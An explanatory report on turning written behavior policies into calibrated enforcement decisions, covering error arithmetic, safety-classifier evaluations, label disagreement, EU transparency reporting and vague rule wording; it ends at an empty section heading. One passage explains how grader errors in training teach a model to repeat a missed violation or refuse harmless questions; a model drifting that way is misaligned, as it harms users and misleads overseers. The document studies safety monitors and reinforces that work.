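# Turning written behavior policies into calibrated yes-or-no enforcement decisions

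## From a written policy to a yes-or-no decision

Policy enforcement means deciding whether particular cases break a written rule. A social network does this when it checks posts against its community standards, an AI company when it checks a chatbot's replies against its safety rules, and a court when it applies a statute. The rules are written in ordinary language, but the decisions are binary, such as whether a post stays up or whether a reply reaches the user. People used to do nearly all of the interpretation, and language models now do a growing share of it. *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), a workshop from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, addressed concerns about using models this way, including how a model handles a rule that two reasonable people would read differently.

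Suppose a company has the policy "The assistant must not give harmful medical advice". A parent asks its chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a two-year-old, and the chatbot answers with an adult dose. An interpreter, the person or model that reads the policy and judges whether a case violates it, gives the reply a violation score of 0.83. The score is higher when a violation seems more likely or more serious. The company has also chosen a cutoff, and any case that scores at or above it counts as a violation. The system flags the reply if the cutoff is 0.7 but passes it if the cutoff is 0.9, even though the policy and the interpreter are the same.

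Some systems hide part of this chain. A human moderator who clicks "remove" never writes down a number, and some models output only a yes or a no. The moderator presumably still acts once their suspicion reaches some level, but nobody else can inspect or change that level. After a yes, the company can choose to withhold the reply, send it to a human reviewer, or simply log it.

### Counting the errors

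Suppose the chatbot produces 10,000 replies and 200 of them really violate the policy. The base rate, the share of all cases that really violate, is then 2%. (This takes for granted a reference label for every reply, the answer that counts as correct when someone checks the interpreter. People dispute such labels, but the arithmetic needs them.)

The interpreter can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a violating case that it does not flag, and the miss rate is the share of violating cases that it lets through. A false alarm is a permitted case that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases that it flags. Give the interpreter a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which sounds respectable:

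| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating replies | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Permitted replies | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flagged replies, 180 are violations. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really violate the policy, is about 27%, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. The reason is the base rate. Five percent of a very large group (9,800 permitted replies) is more than ninety percent of a small one. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*,

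precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

If half of the replies were violations, the same interpreter would flag 4,750 replies, 4,500 of them correctly, and its precision would be 95%. Precision measured on a test set with many violations is therefore a very poor guide to precision on live traffic with few.

Accuracy is an even worse guide. The interpreter decides 9,490 of the 10,000 replies correctly, or 94.9%, but a program that never flags anything would score 98%. For this reason, researchers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 also depends on the mix of cases: it is about 41% for the interpreter in the table and 92% for the same interpreter at a base rate of one half.

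### Trained-in and supplied policies

A policy can get into a model through training, or the model can receive the text at the moment of judging.

Training a classifier is the older method. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company built its earlier safety classifiers. People collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a fixed policy, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learns what the unsafe examples have in common without being given the policy itself. It can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but editing the policy does not change it. If the company decides that dosages copied from a package leaflet are now acceptable medical advice, someone has to relabel examples and train the classifier again.

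When a model takes the policy text as part of its input, an edit to the policy takes effect with the next case. *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster model of this kind, gives the usual reason for this design, which is that developers cannot list every constraint before training and the constraints change faster than anyone can retrain. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) isolates the ability to follow a supplied policy with a test that keeps the image the same but changes the policy, and with it the correct decision. A classifier with one built-in policy gives one answer per image, so it must get one case in every such pair wrong.

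A classifier does not necessarily follow a policy pasted into its prompt. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier, still sorted cases into its own fixed categories when given the policy as context. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard as a control for this reason.

Supplying the policy to the model makes its wording matter much more. Under the older method, a sloppy sentence could remain in a policy for years because labelers filled the gap with their own habits, which the classifier then learned. A model that works from the policy has only the text and its own background assumptions. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI concedes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a safety goal into precise operational rules, and that the gaps lead to inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.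 In response, it published ready-made policies, written as prompts, on six subjects, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges.

### A worked case: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI wrote those prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models released on October 29, 2025, that anyone can download and run. The larger has about 120 billion parameters and the smaller about 20 billion. Both are versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models, trained further to classify content under a written policy. Each takes the policy and the content as input and returns its classification and reasoning. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with higher settings being slower but more careful.

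In practice, the policy is a structured prompt. A template in LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* defines key terms, lists content that violates the policy (label 1) and content that does not (label 0), and ends with examples of each. A medical-advice policy written this way would have to define "harmful" and "medical advice" and specify whether an adult dose for a toddler is a violation. A shorter policy, from Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, is a single sentence against requests for credentials or secret keys. The model returns a 1 or a 0, and a few lines of code block the request if the answer is 1. The code sets no cutoff. The model applies one implicitly, and the developer can influence it only through the wording of the policy.

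This approach still uses labels. OpenAI developed it for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says that training rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labeling tasks. The model learns from these labels how to get from a policy to a verdict, whereas older classifiers learned the boundary of one policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) first reports multi-policy accuracy. The evaluators give the model one piece of content and several policies at once, and the model scores a point only if its answers match the reference labels under every policy. The report also gives F1 scores on two public test sets, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which consists of user queries to an open-source chatbot.

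| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The model's accuracy on each individual policy is higher than 46.3%, but it is hard to say by how much because the report does not give the number of policies per case. If errors were independent, a model would reach 46.3% by being right about 86% of the time on each of five policies, or about 93% of the time on each of ten. The comparison with plain gpt-oss is more informative. The extra training raised the larger model's multi-policy accuracy by almost 14 points but its F1 scores by less than three, so it seems to have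 helped most with keeping several policies separate. On ToxicChat, where the policy was one short prompt, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than either safeguard model.

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, so a company with a stable policy and many good labels may do better with such a classifier. Second, the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI also warns in the same report that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given, which matters for developers who audit decisions by reading the explanations.

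gpt-oss-safeguard did worse on *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a harder test from outside the company. The test pairs 1,000 conversations with three policies each and asks models to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle ones add exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restate everything in invented concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned about safety in training. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the full set of broken rules right in 38.6% of cases on the easiest policies, 2.0% on the middle ones and 0.2% on the hardest. GPT-5.5, a stronger general model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%.

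When Zhang and colleagues instead gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with the relevant context already in order, its exact matches rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that the model handles a rule and its exceptions fairly well when someone has put them together, but fails to find and combine them in a long document. This matters because real policies contain many exceptions. However, three language models set the reference labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with just over 90% of the sample they checked. Wrong labels can also lower an all-or-nothing score, so some of the apparent failures may be labeling errors.

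More than a year on, gpt-oss-safeguard appears to have no replacement. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 contains no successor, and its help pages describe the pair of models as a research preview. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents a far smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that takes a supplied policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announces a similar model and advertises its decisions as calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are violations. Operators of models that return a score can again set the cutoff themselves.

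### Where the decisions go

The same error costs more in some uses than in others.

False alarms do the most harm when a platform removes posts automatically. At the rates in the example, the platform would remove 490 permitted posts to catch 180 violating ones. If a person reviews flagged posts first, a false alarm takes up the reviewer's time, but the post's author may never notice. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives its new classifier for child sexual abuse material only to organizations that can review what it flags and report it to the responsible US clearinghouse. A false alarm reported without review could put an innocent person under suspicion, while a miss leaves the material in circulation.

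When a system blocks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, misses usually become more important to avoid than false alarms. A miss gives the parent the adult dose. A false alarm withholds a harmless answer, which is annoying and sometimes worse, but the parent can ask a pharmacist. The check also has to be fast because the user is waiting. OpenAI handles both problems in biology and self-harm with two stages. A small, fast classifier with high recall picks out content in the sensitive area, and Safety Reasoner then examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches.

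In the medical example, a second interpreter with the same error rates could reread the 670 flagged replies. If its errors are independent of the first interpreter's, it keeps 162 of the 180 violations and only about 25 of the 490 false alarms, so precision rises from 27% to about 87%. It also misses 18 violations, in addition to the 20 the first stage missed. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a reply that misleads one model will often mislead another.

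Developers also use interpreters to grade a model's conduct in tests. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-safeguard, using language models to check whether its replies in ordinary chat were unsafe under company policy. Misses matter most in a test that decides whether a model is fit for release, because a clean result permits the release. False alarms distort measurements of how often a model misbehaves. The example interpreter would report violations in 6.7% of replies when the true figure is 2%, and in 5% of replies from a model that never violated the policy. An evaluator who knows the error rates can recover the true figure by calculating (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives 2%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. An evaluator who wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 6% would get about 0.8%.

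In training, the grader's verdict becomes a reward, and the model shifts toward whatever behavior is rewarded. Scattered errors partly cancel out over many examples, but a recurring miss keeps rewarding one kind of violation, so the model tends to produce more of it. Recurring false alarms teach it to refuse harmless questions. Misses that follow a pattern are therefore the most damaging errors in training, even when the overall miss rate is low.

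In all of these uses, errors can come from the text of the policy, the interpreter's reading of it, the score, or the cutoff.

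## What counts as a correct decision

Calculating the error rates in the medical example required a reference label for every reply. Someone has to supply those labels, and different people can label the same case differently.

### Whose answer counts

Here is an example of a borderline reply under the medical-advice policy. An adult with back pain asks the chatbot whether it is safe to take more ibuprofen than the package allows. The chatbot answers that the package limit is 1,200 mg a day, that doctors sometimes prescribe 2,400 mg, and that a healthy adult can take the higher amount for two or three days.

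The policy's author calls this a violation because she wrote the policy partly to stop the chatbot from encouraging people to exceed package limits. A physician trained to apply the policy permits it because the risk to a healthy adult over three days is low. Thirteen of twenty ordinary readers call it a violation. The system withholds the reply, and the user appeals, explaining that his doctor had already prescribed him 2,400 mg. The reviewer reverses the decision. An interpreter that flags the reply is therefore correct if judged by the author or the majority of readers, but not if judged by the physician or the outcome of the appeal.

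Each of these labels has some merit. The author knows what the policy is for, but she can rule on only a few cases and may rely on intentions she never wrote down. The physician knows the medicine but may apply the profession's standard of harm instead of the policy's. The majority shows how people subject to the policy are likely to understand it, which matters if they are supposed to follow it, but thirteen laypeople can easily be wrong about a dose. An appeal often brings new facts. Here the reviewer learned a fact that the interpreter didn't have, so the reversal does not show that the interpreter misread the policy.

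"Ordinary readers" also differ from one another. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes research on cyberbullying in which outside labelers noticed fewer implicit references to bullying than the people who had written the posts. Bhandari advises deciding first what the labels are for, because a moderation system needs labelers to apply one set of rules and a study of how opinions vary needs them to give their own opinions.

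A yes-or-no label does not show whether the labeler used the written rules. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of people sort 200 sentences into subjective and objective under 12 written criteria. One pair gave only the label, and reported relying increasingly on their own judgment and consulting the criteria mainly for hard sentences. The other pair named the criteria that applied, which determined the label. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, this second pair scored 46 and 58 on the labels in the two halves of the material, but only 29 and 39 on the criteria, so they often reached the same label for different reasons. The exact figures mean little with two people per method, and naming criteria took two and a half times as long. But a company that records only yes or no cannot find such disagreements, which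 matter as soon as it edits one of the criteria.

### Asking about a fact and asking about a rule

The wording of the question also changes the label, even when two wordings should logically give the same result. For example, a landlord who bans aggressive dogs could ask people "Is this dog aggressive?" and treat every yes as a violation, or he could show them the rule and ask whether the dog breaks it.

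*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes covering dress, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or text snippets per code, and 20 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each item under each condition. In the descriptive condition, people saw no rule and said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

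Labelers' answers implied more violations in the descriptive condition, where no rule was mentioned. The average share of labelers whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in that condition for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The gap was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, rising to 63% among meals whose features were in dispute.

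The gap remained in a third condition, in which people judged the features after learning the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This condition tested whether the rule affects judgments by supplying context, since "high skin exposure" means something different at an office than at a party. The gap also did not depend on whether people gave their verdict before or after judging the features, or on whether they were asked about violating the rule or complying with it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a yes amounts to an accusation. For example, saying that a medium-sized dog breaks the rule could lead to its owner losing it, while calling the dog "large" is at worst a poor description.

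The difference carries over to models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against normative labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms under all four codes. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. On the forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with about 2% from switching to a larger model.

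These extra errors count as errors only if the normative label is correct. Balagopalan and colleagues think it is when the aim is to reproduce human judgments of violations, but they leave open whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. A policy author who wants no leniency in close cases could reasonably prefer the descriptive labels. The codes were also simple and the labelers had nothing at stake, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in real enforcement.

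Even a small gap between the labels and the policy would matter when violations are rare. Suppose a company asks labelers whether each of the 10,000 replies "contains risky health information", and they say yes to the 200 real violations and to 300 permitted replies. An interpreter that learned these labels perfectly would flag 500 replies with 40% precision. The company would not detect the problem by testing against the same labels, because this interpreter would appear to make no errors. An interpreter that flagged exactly the 200 real violations would appear to miss 60% of the violations.

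### When more than one answer is defensible

For the ibuprofen reply, a careful reader might find both "violation" and "permitted" reasonable. An evaluator can record such a judgment in three ways. With forced choice, each reader picks one answer, and the evaluator usually keeps only the majority answer. With recorded disagreement, the evaluator keeps the share of readers who picked each answer. With a response set, each reader marks every answer they find reasonable.

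Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show what forced choice loses. Let *s* be the share of readers who find only "violation" reasonable, *u* the share who find both answers reasonable, and *p* the probability that a reader in the second group picks "violation" when forced to choose. Then

share choosing "violation" = *s* + *pu*,

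share finding "violation" reasonable = *s* + *u*.

Suppose *s* is 30% and *u* is 40%. If people lean toward leniency, with *p* at one quarter, 40% of them choose "violation" and the majority label is "permitted". Suppose a language model, run many times on the same reply, has the same *s* and *u* but leans the other way, with *p* at three quarters. It chooses "violation" 60% of the time, and the evaluator records an error, even though the model differs from the people only in how it chooses when both answers are defensible.

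Forced choices cannot show whether readers are torn. If 40% choose "violation", every reader may be sure of their answer, or some may find both answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if readers never make careless mistakes, an evaluator can recover the response sets (the answers each reader finds reasonable) only when the form gives every combination of answers its own option, such as a "maybe" that means "both are reasonable". In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, the usual forced-choice validation selected models that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

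The number of readers also matters. In simulations for an earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), decisions based on one reader's answer differed from those based on the whole population of readers for 30% of items. The simulated items were far more contentious than ordinary traffic, where most cases are clear, so 30% is too high for a typical moderation queue, but it may be about right for the borderline cases in one. Going from one reader per item to three improved the choice of model more than any other change tested.

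The system must still either send a reply or withhold it, so each of the three methods needs a rule for ties. Under forced choice, every reader applies a private rule that nobody can inspect. Recorded disagreement can also produce a binary decision, but it requires a public rule. For example, the operator might count a reply as a violation if at least half of the readers say so, and could later change "half" to "two thirds" without collecting new labels. Similarly, a court that requires a unanimous jury uses a publicly known rule to reach a binary verdict, even though individual jurors may have doubts.

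The objection is stronger against response sets. If either answer counts as correct on a borderline case, an interpreter can withhold a reply from one user and send the same reply to another without either decision counting as an error. Borderline cases also disappear from the error rates. Suppose 400 of the 9,800 permitted replies in the example are borderline and the interpreter flagged 200 of them. Leaving out those 400 replies lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3.1%, but the system still withholds as many replies as before. Response sets are therefore a good way to compare interpreters, but for enforcement the operator has to add a default for cases where both answers are reasonable and check that the interpreter follows it.

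### Recovering the true violation rate

Once the operator has settled on a reference label, it can use an imperfect interpreter to estimate how many violations there really are. Flags come from violating cases that the interpreter catches and from permitted cases that it flags by mistake. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*,

flag rate = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Solving for *b* gives

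*b* = (flag rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

This calculation recovered the 2% base rate in the running example, (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85. The denominator is the rate at which the interpreter flags violating cases minus the rate at which it flags permitted ones. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about the base rate.

The test set can have a different base rate from live traffic, because *m* and *f* each describe one group of cases separately. But the cases within each group must be as difficult as those in live traffic. A company might measure its false-alarm rate on permitted replies about cooking and travel, where mistakes are rare, and then apply the formula to traffic full of harmless questions about doses. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% in the test and 8% in live traffic. The interpreter now flags 964 of the 10,000 replies, and the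 formula gives a base rate of 5.5%, although the true rate is still 2%. If the live false-alarm rate were 3%, the formula would give a negative number.

An error in the miss rate matters much less here. If the interpreter misses 30% of violations but the company believes it misses 10%, the estimate falls only from 2% to about 1.5%. When violations are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, since it applies to 98% of the cases. Even a test on the right kind of cases needs to be large. A false-alarm rate of 5% measured on 1,000 permitted replies has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the base rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 3.5%.

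It is safer to label a random sample of the live cases. Guerdan and colleagues discuss prediction-powered inference, which combines such a sample with the interpreter's decisions on everything else. In its simplest form, this method corrects the overall flag rate by the average difference between label and flag in the sample. A typical sample of 1,000 replies would contain 49 false alarms and 2 misses, so the estimate is 6.7% − 4.9% + 0.2%, again 2%. But with so many false alarms, this simple version is less precise than ignoring the interpreter and counting the roughly 20 violations in the sample. Any problems with the labels also affect both estimates, so a physician's labels yield the rate of violations as physicians see them.

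### What platforms must report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of these measurements by law. Article 15 requires providers to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break the indicators down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a common template, which requires providers to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content and describe how they calculated the figures. Miss and false-alarm rates appear only as examples of further indicators providers may discuss, and the instructions for these fields do not specify whose judgment supplies the reference label.

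The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. The last column below is a calculation from the other three. The share of wrong decisions, divided by the number of errors per violating case, gives the base rate in whatever set of cases the platform used:

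base rate = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
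| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Taken at face value, the figures in YouTube's row for user content mean that its automated systems missed more than 99.8% of violations and were still 98.9% accurate, so high accuracy means little here. The row is less exact than it looks, because YouTube gave ranges where the template requires single values. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same cases, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% imply accuracy of at least 89%, and its reported accuracy is lower.

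The implied base rates also make the recall figures hard to compare. Far less than 96% of what people post on TikTok violates its rules, so TikTok's figures must come from a very selective set of cases. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, from the trade outlet Mobile Marketing Reads, describes the same two numbers differently. In its account, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. If that is where the "recall" comes from, its denominator is probably the violating content that TikTok found by some means, so undetected violations do not count as misses. Facebook's much lower 52% seems to come from a mix of cases closer to ordinary traffic, where misses are harder to avoid and harder to leave out of the count.

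Platforms complied poorly with the language requirement. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A classifier can work well in English and badly in Maltese, and readers can't see that difference in an overall figure.

### Appeals as evidence of error

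Platforms must also report how many of their decisions were upheld or reversed, both in their own complaints systems and before independent dispute bodies. According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, an overview in the European criminal-law journal eucrim, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This figure covers only resolved disputes, so it does not measure how often platforms' decisions are wrong overall.

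The reversal rate on appeal does not by itself show how often a platform is wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. For example, a platform might make 10,000 removals, of which 500 (5%) are mistakes. If a fifth of the wrongly treated users appeal and only 1% of the others do, reviewers receive 100 good appeals and 95 bad ones, and they reverse 51% of the decisions they review. If everyone were equally likely to appeal, the same reversal rate would mean that about half of all removals were mistakes.

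Misses are even less visible. Someone whose violating post stays up has no reason to complain, so another person must notice the post and challenge the decision. Some people do, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists potentially violating content left online among the disputes that this independent body accepts. But the parent who received an adult dose for a two-year-old may never learn that the reply was wrong, and all 20 misses in the running example could go unappealed.

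Settlements distort the count further. Under the Commission's template, a complaint that the user withdraws after reaching an agreement goes into a separate category for cases without a decision. A platform that settles its weakest cases early therefore shows fewer reversals than one that defends them, even if both made the same mistakes. Appeals are still useful for discovering kinds of error, such as a classifier that keeps removing breast-cancer information as nudity. To learn how common an error is, the platform has to review a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave content up, in the same way it would review an appeal.

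## Vague and ambiguous wording, and how it is measured

Readers who agree on every fact about a reply can still disagree about whether it breaks the policy, because the wording leaves the answer open. People call almost any such wording "vague" or "ambiguous", so it helps to separate four things those words can mean.

A text is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. Suppose the company expands its policy to "The assistant must not give harmful medical advice or diet plans". This could ban only harmful diet plans or all diet plans. A reader who passes a sensible meal plan and a reader who flags it are in effect applying two different policies. Courts face the same problem. A US statute punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the defendant had lied on a form for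 his employer, which mailed it to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court had to decide whether "knowingly" applied to the agency's involvement as well as the lie.

A word, such as "harmful" in the original policy, is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Telling a healthy adult to take 400 mg of ibuprofen is harmless and telling them to take 40,000 mg is harmful, but there is no single milligram at which the advice becomes harmful. A dictionary does not help, because readers already know what "harmful" means.

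A policy can be general without being vague, though people often confuse the two. "The assistant must not name a dose of any medicine" covers everything from cough syrup to chemotherapy, yet readers would rarely disagree about whether a reply names a dose. The policy is clear, though it may be a bad one because it stops the chatbot from repeating the dose on a package leaflet.

A gap is a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose the policy is "The assistant must not recommend a dose above the package limit", and the company later lets the chatbot order from a pharmacy. The chatbot orders adult-strength tablets for a toddler without recommending anything. The policy is clear but does not cover this order, although its author would surely have wanted it to. A drafter can fix an ambiguity by choosing one meaning and a gap by adding new text, but can usually only narrow vagueness.

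### No vehicles in the park

The best-known hard example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in 1958. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where the word's meaning doesn't settle the answer and the judge has to choose. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the case of a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, so the doubt comes from the purpose of the rule rather than the meaning of "vehicle".

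In David Turner's online game, players read this rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then decide a series of cases, including a broken Second World War tank that is part of a memorial. Dan Luu's essay *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* analyzes the answers of 36,902 players, most of them readers of the technology forum Hacker News. They gave 9,432 different sets of answers. Only 11.7% chose the most common set, which a popular comment on the forum had called crystal-clear. The next two sets, at 8.5% and 6.5%, differed only in their answer about the tank.

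These figures make the players look more divided than they were on any one case. If 90% of players gave the majority answer to each of twenty questions, and their answers were independent, only 12% would give the majority answer to all twenty. So the players who saw a clear majority on most questions could be right too. The distribution of answers across cases is better evidence of vagueness. When the cases are ranked by the share of players who saw a violation, that share falls smoothly, with no sudden drop where most players draw the line.

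### Rules and standards

A policy writer can settle debatable cases in advance or leave them to whoever applies the policy. Louis Kaplow's "Rules Versus Standards" (1992) treats this choice mainly as a matter of timing and cost. A rule, such as a ban on driving over 55 miles per hour, gets its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterward, when a judge decides whether a particular speed was excessive. With a rule, the lawmaker works out once which speeds are too dangerous, while with a standard every driver has to guess and every court has to work it out again.

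The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. Let *C* be the extra cost of working out the content in advance, *s* the cost of deciding a case under the standard, and *r* the cost of deciding it under the rule. The rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

*C* / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose physicians would need 400 hours to turn "harmful medical advice" into a list of dose limits and exceptions, and the list would cut a human reviewer's time per reply from ten minutes to six. After 6,000 replies, the time saved would exceed the time spent writing the list. The list is worth writing for a company that reviews 10,000 replies a month, but probably not for one that reviews a few hundred a year.

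Kaplow also considers the people who must obey the law. Learning a rule is easier for them than predicting how a judge will apply a standard, so more of them will find out what the law requires and act on it. But he notes that rules need not be cruder than standards, because a rule can contain every exception that a judge would have considered. Such a rule takes a lot of work to write and is hard to apply, as tests of safety models on SafePyramid's longer policies showed.

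A language model reads a reply in seconds under either wording, so *s* − *r* is tiny and the savings per case no longer justify much drafting. The main reason to write rules is then predictability. Developers and users still need to know in advance what the policy forbids, and the company needs similar replies to get the same decision.

The U.S. Constitution also requires criminal laws to be predictable. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a criminal statute if people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess what it means. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passersby. The Court found that the ordinance specified no standard of conduct at all, which it distinguished from setting an imprecise standard that people can still understand.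 The doctrine binds governments, not companies, but a user who loses an account under a ban on "harmful" content could make much the same complaint.

There are good reasons to leave some language open. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, point out that open language lets a law adapt to technologies its drafters did not foresee and lets judges and agencies apply general principles to very different cases. Making a policy more precise can therefore create gaps. For example, a list of dose limits does not cover a medicine that comes onto the market next year, while a ban on harmful advice does.

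In its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI now relies more on models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries, so the document still combines rules with standards.

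The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. In Hart's terms, such examples illustrate the core but do not clarify the penumbra.

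### Who decides that a text is unclear

Michael Chermside, a Hacker News reader, objected to the claim that the park rule was crystal clear. He suggested asking whether different people will give the same answers, rather than whether the answers are clear to you. Legal scholars had already found that this distinction matters in practice.

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, point out that a judge who calls a statute ambiguous could be reporting personal uncertainty or claiming that ordinary readers of English would disagree about its meaning. They asked nearly 1,000 law students about statutes from real cases. When students said whether a statute was ambiguous to them, their policy preferences strongly influenced their answers. This bias did not appear when they said whether ordinary readers would agree on the statute's meaning.

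Preferences also affect what people think a statute means. In the follow-up *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), the same three researchers surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. One case concerned a law that lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offense. The defendant had offered to trade his gun for cocaine. Students first said which outcome they preferred as a matter of policy, then interpreted the text while trying to set that preference aside.

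Students tended to favor the reading that led to their preferred outcome, whether they were looking for the text's ordinary meaning or the drafters' intent. Their preferences had less influence among those who judged how ordinary readers would understand the text, but still affected predictions of what a court would do.

The results are a reason to distrust a policy team that declares its own policy clear, because team members who like the decisions they expect from it may not notice that others would decide differently. The participants were first-year students rather than judges, however, and some may have come to prefer whatever outcome they thought the law required. Asking team members how ordinary readers would apply the policy is better than asking whether it is clear, and the company can also collect those readers' decisions directly. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, notes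 that jurists often treat ordinary meaning as an empirical matter.

### Measuring vagueness as disagreement

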